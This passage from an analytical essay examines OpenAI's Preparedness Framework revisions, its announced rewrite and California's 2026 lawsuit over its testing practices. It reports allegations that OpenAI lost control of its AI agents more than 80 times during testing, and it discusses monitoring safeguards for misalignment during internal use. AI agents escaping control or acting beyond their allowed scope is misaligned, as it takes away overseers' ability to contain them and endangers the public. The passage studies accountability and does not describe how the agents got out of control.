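The direction test needs decisions from more than one summer, and OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework adds several. OpenAI had called the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document". In the revision, it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the less developed Research Categories. It split model autonomy into three categories, keeping only AI self-improvement among the Tracked Categories and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the Research Categories. It dropped the Low and Medium levels and gave safety drills a lower priority.

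OpenAI also revised the framework to require the misalignment safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI said the revision focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthened the requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, agreed that the structure was better and welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use. But it argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not said how confident the company had to be that a safeguard worked.

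One addition points the other way, allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had given itself a similar allowance six months earlier. OpenAI listed its addition in the changelog under the verb "Clarify", while Anthropic did not list its own.

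Since the changelog also records the removals, the revision was largely an open change of mind. The dispute is about the reasons. OpenAI explained that it would track only capabilities that met five criteria, including that the danger be measurable and the harm severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that the threat models for long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that applied them. The drafters may have written the criteria first and accepted the results, or they may have decided which categories to drop and then looked for a principle that excluded them. The published text would be the same either way, and only dated drafts could show which came first.

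Critics objected at the time. In the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi strongly disliked the change to long-range autonomy and thought it clearly untrue that the danger was too immature to track. He could accept the lower priority for nuclear weapons, so he did not oppose every removal. His objection matters for the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because OpenAI later relied on the absence of a capability that it had stopped tracking closely.

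OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation, including election interference, again among the risks it assesses. The list appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European rules. OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. Still, the return of manipulation in a document that covers legal duties suggests that a company's list of serious dangers depends partly on who decides what has to be on it.

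### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the July incident. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November, so outsiders can only compare the April 2025 text with the practices OpenAI has announced since.

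| Unclear point in the April 2025 framework | What OpenAI has done or announced since | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the misalignment safeguard apply only to models with long-range autonomy? | In February 2026 it said yes; since August it has required monitoring without stating that condition | Stricter in practice |
| Does a model count as Critical if nobody can rule it out? | It tightened controls on Astra on that ground | Stricter |
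| What does "all severity levels" require? | It has not explained | No change |
| Does "halt further development" mean stopping everything? | It paused some work and continued the rest | Looser than the plain words |
| Must the new version come before the first Critical model? | It named Astra Critical while still using the old version | Looser |
| What must staff show before training continues? | It wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Stricter, but partly an aim |

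The change on long-range autonomy is the clearest. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, such as code execution, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Staff can check whether a model uses tools and how it compares with an earlier model, so the new trigger leaves less room for argument than one based on a capability that nobody can measure well. In September, OpenAI added that its safeguards for Astra must cover the danger of a model acting on its own during internal development as well as after release.

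OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other internal work in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous. A sincere reader of the old provision could have made that choice, since the provision covered only large-scale internal deployment. The new rule removes the doubt about which uses must be monitored.

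However, the stricter rules are in blog posts, so OpenAI can revise or abandon them without changing the framework or writing a changelog entry. The posts are also loosely worded. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety group and a committee of the board "may" review its decisions at each stage of development, whereas the April 2025 framework requires the group to assess every deployment within its scope. The difference may be only a matter of style, but if the new framework also uses "may", a required review would become optional.

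The *Frontier Governance Framework* raises a similar problem with the promise to halt. OpenAI names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as the one California's SB 53 requires. Its highest tier of cyber risk uses the Critical definition almost word for word, but without the promise to halt. Under it, OpenAI may approve continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI says it still uses the Preparedness Framework, so it has not withdrawn the promise, and lawyers drafting a compliance document have an ordinary reason to leave out commitments the law doesn't require. Still, the omission would make it harder for a regulator to enforce the halt under SB 53.

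It is also uncertain who will remember the reasons for the old provisions when the new text is written. OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI broke up the group that knew the framework best shortly before starting to rewrite it. Staff might then truthfully say that they did not know what a provision was for, but it would be fair to ask why the company had not recorded what the team knew before disbanding it.

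### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. He also alleges that it misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. He makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means that he believes them but has not yet proved them.

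Bonta makes this claim in the opening of the complaint but does not name the policies there. He may mean the Preparedness Framework, or unpublished rules about how staff should run tests. If he means unpublished rules, outsiders can't judge whether they were ambiguous, because they have never had the text. If he means the framework, OpenAI could answer with a looser reading, as it did in February, and the court might then have to decide what a provision meant.

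The suit relies on laws much older than SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance. A court could probably decide that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, or that its testing endangered the public, without deciding what staff thought "Critical" meant. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". To prove that, he would need records of what its staff believed at the time, as the whistleblowers did against SuperValu.

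He complains that he has received very few. His office served a subpoena in September, and he alleges that OpenAI has responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. Even without redactions, messages to outsiders would be poor evidence of interpretation, because people usually argue about what a provision requires in messages to colleagues and agree on what to say before they write to another company.

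Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, a full list would be more useful for the direction test than any collection of public disputes, because it would include incidents that no reporter had heard of. For each incident, the files might show whether anybody asked if a threshold had been crossed, what the answer was, and whether the answer changed when a release was near.

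OpenAI's alleged reluctance is weak evidence of what those files contain. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies with damaging records give a thin response to a subpoena 90 per cent of the time, and companies with harmless records do so 70 per cent of the time because their lawyers routinely object to broad requests. An observer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a company's records were damaging should raise that to only about 56 per cent after a thin response.

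Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Johnson printed an answer from OpenAI to the lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times quoted statements in which the company had called the July incident a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. In its November post, two days after the suit, OpenAI listed the precautions it had taken since July, including holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until the model could meet the company's safety standards. None of these statements answers the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies earlier, or the complaint about the subpoenas.

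OpenAI can now answer the complaint or ask a judge to dismiss it. If the case continues, Bonta can demand documents and question staff under oath. OpenAI can withhold legal advice from him and ask the judge to keep sensitive documents from the public, so Bonta may learn much more than outsiders do. A settlement could end the case before any records come out, although GM's settlement shows prosecutors can insist on an agreed statement of facts. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and an employee who kept a draft or message could supply it long before a trial.

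### Records from auditors, evaluators and the EU code

A lawsuit starts after the harm has happened, when the people involved have reasons to be careful about what they say. Outside audits, embedded evaluators and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could each create records earlier.

An auditor who checks whether a company has followed a provision first has to find out what the company thinks the provision requires, so the auditor's notes would contain a dated interpretation. If an outside auditor had reviewed OpenAI's safeguards for High cyber models in the autumn of 2025, the notes would probably show whether staff already believed that the misalignment safeguard depended on long-range autonomy. But the audits and certifications that OpenAI lists in the *Frontier Governance Framework* are for information security, and an auditor who checks who can reach the model weights doesn't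 need to ask what "Critical" means. Because a company chooses and pays its auditor, the notes would be more useful if the auditor had to keep them and a regulator could ask for them.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company while it trains and tests models. She could see disagreements that never reach a formal report, such as an engineer asking in a meeting whether the promise to halt applies. She could ask the person who drafted the promise that same afternoon and record the answer. Her account would be stronger evidence than an employee's because she would have less to gain from a launch. But after a year she might come to share her colleagues' assumptions, as NASA's engineers did, and a confidentiality agreement could stop her from disclosing what she saw.

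The EU code would mainly add written justifications. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the code, so the full version may contain more. In the summary, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Such a record, dated before a release, would show which safeguards staff thought they needed. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the code, it must draw up a plan to fix this. It also promises to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update to the document.

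That last promise covers changes to the text. A note like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card might not count as an update, so the company might not have to log or explain it. A developer could close this gap by recording every decision about an unclear provision in its changelog, with the date, the name of the person who decided, and the other reading staff considered.
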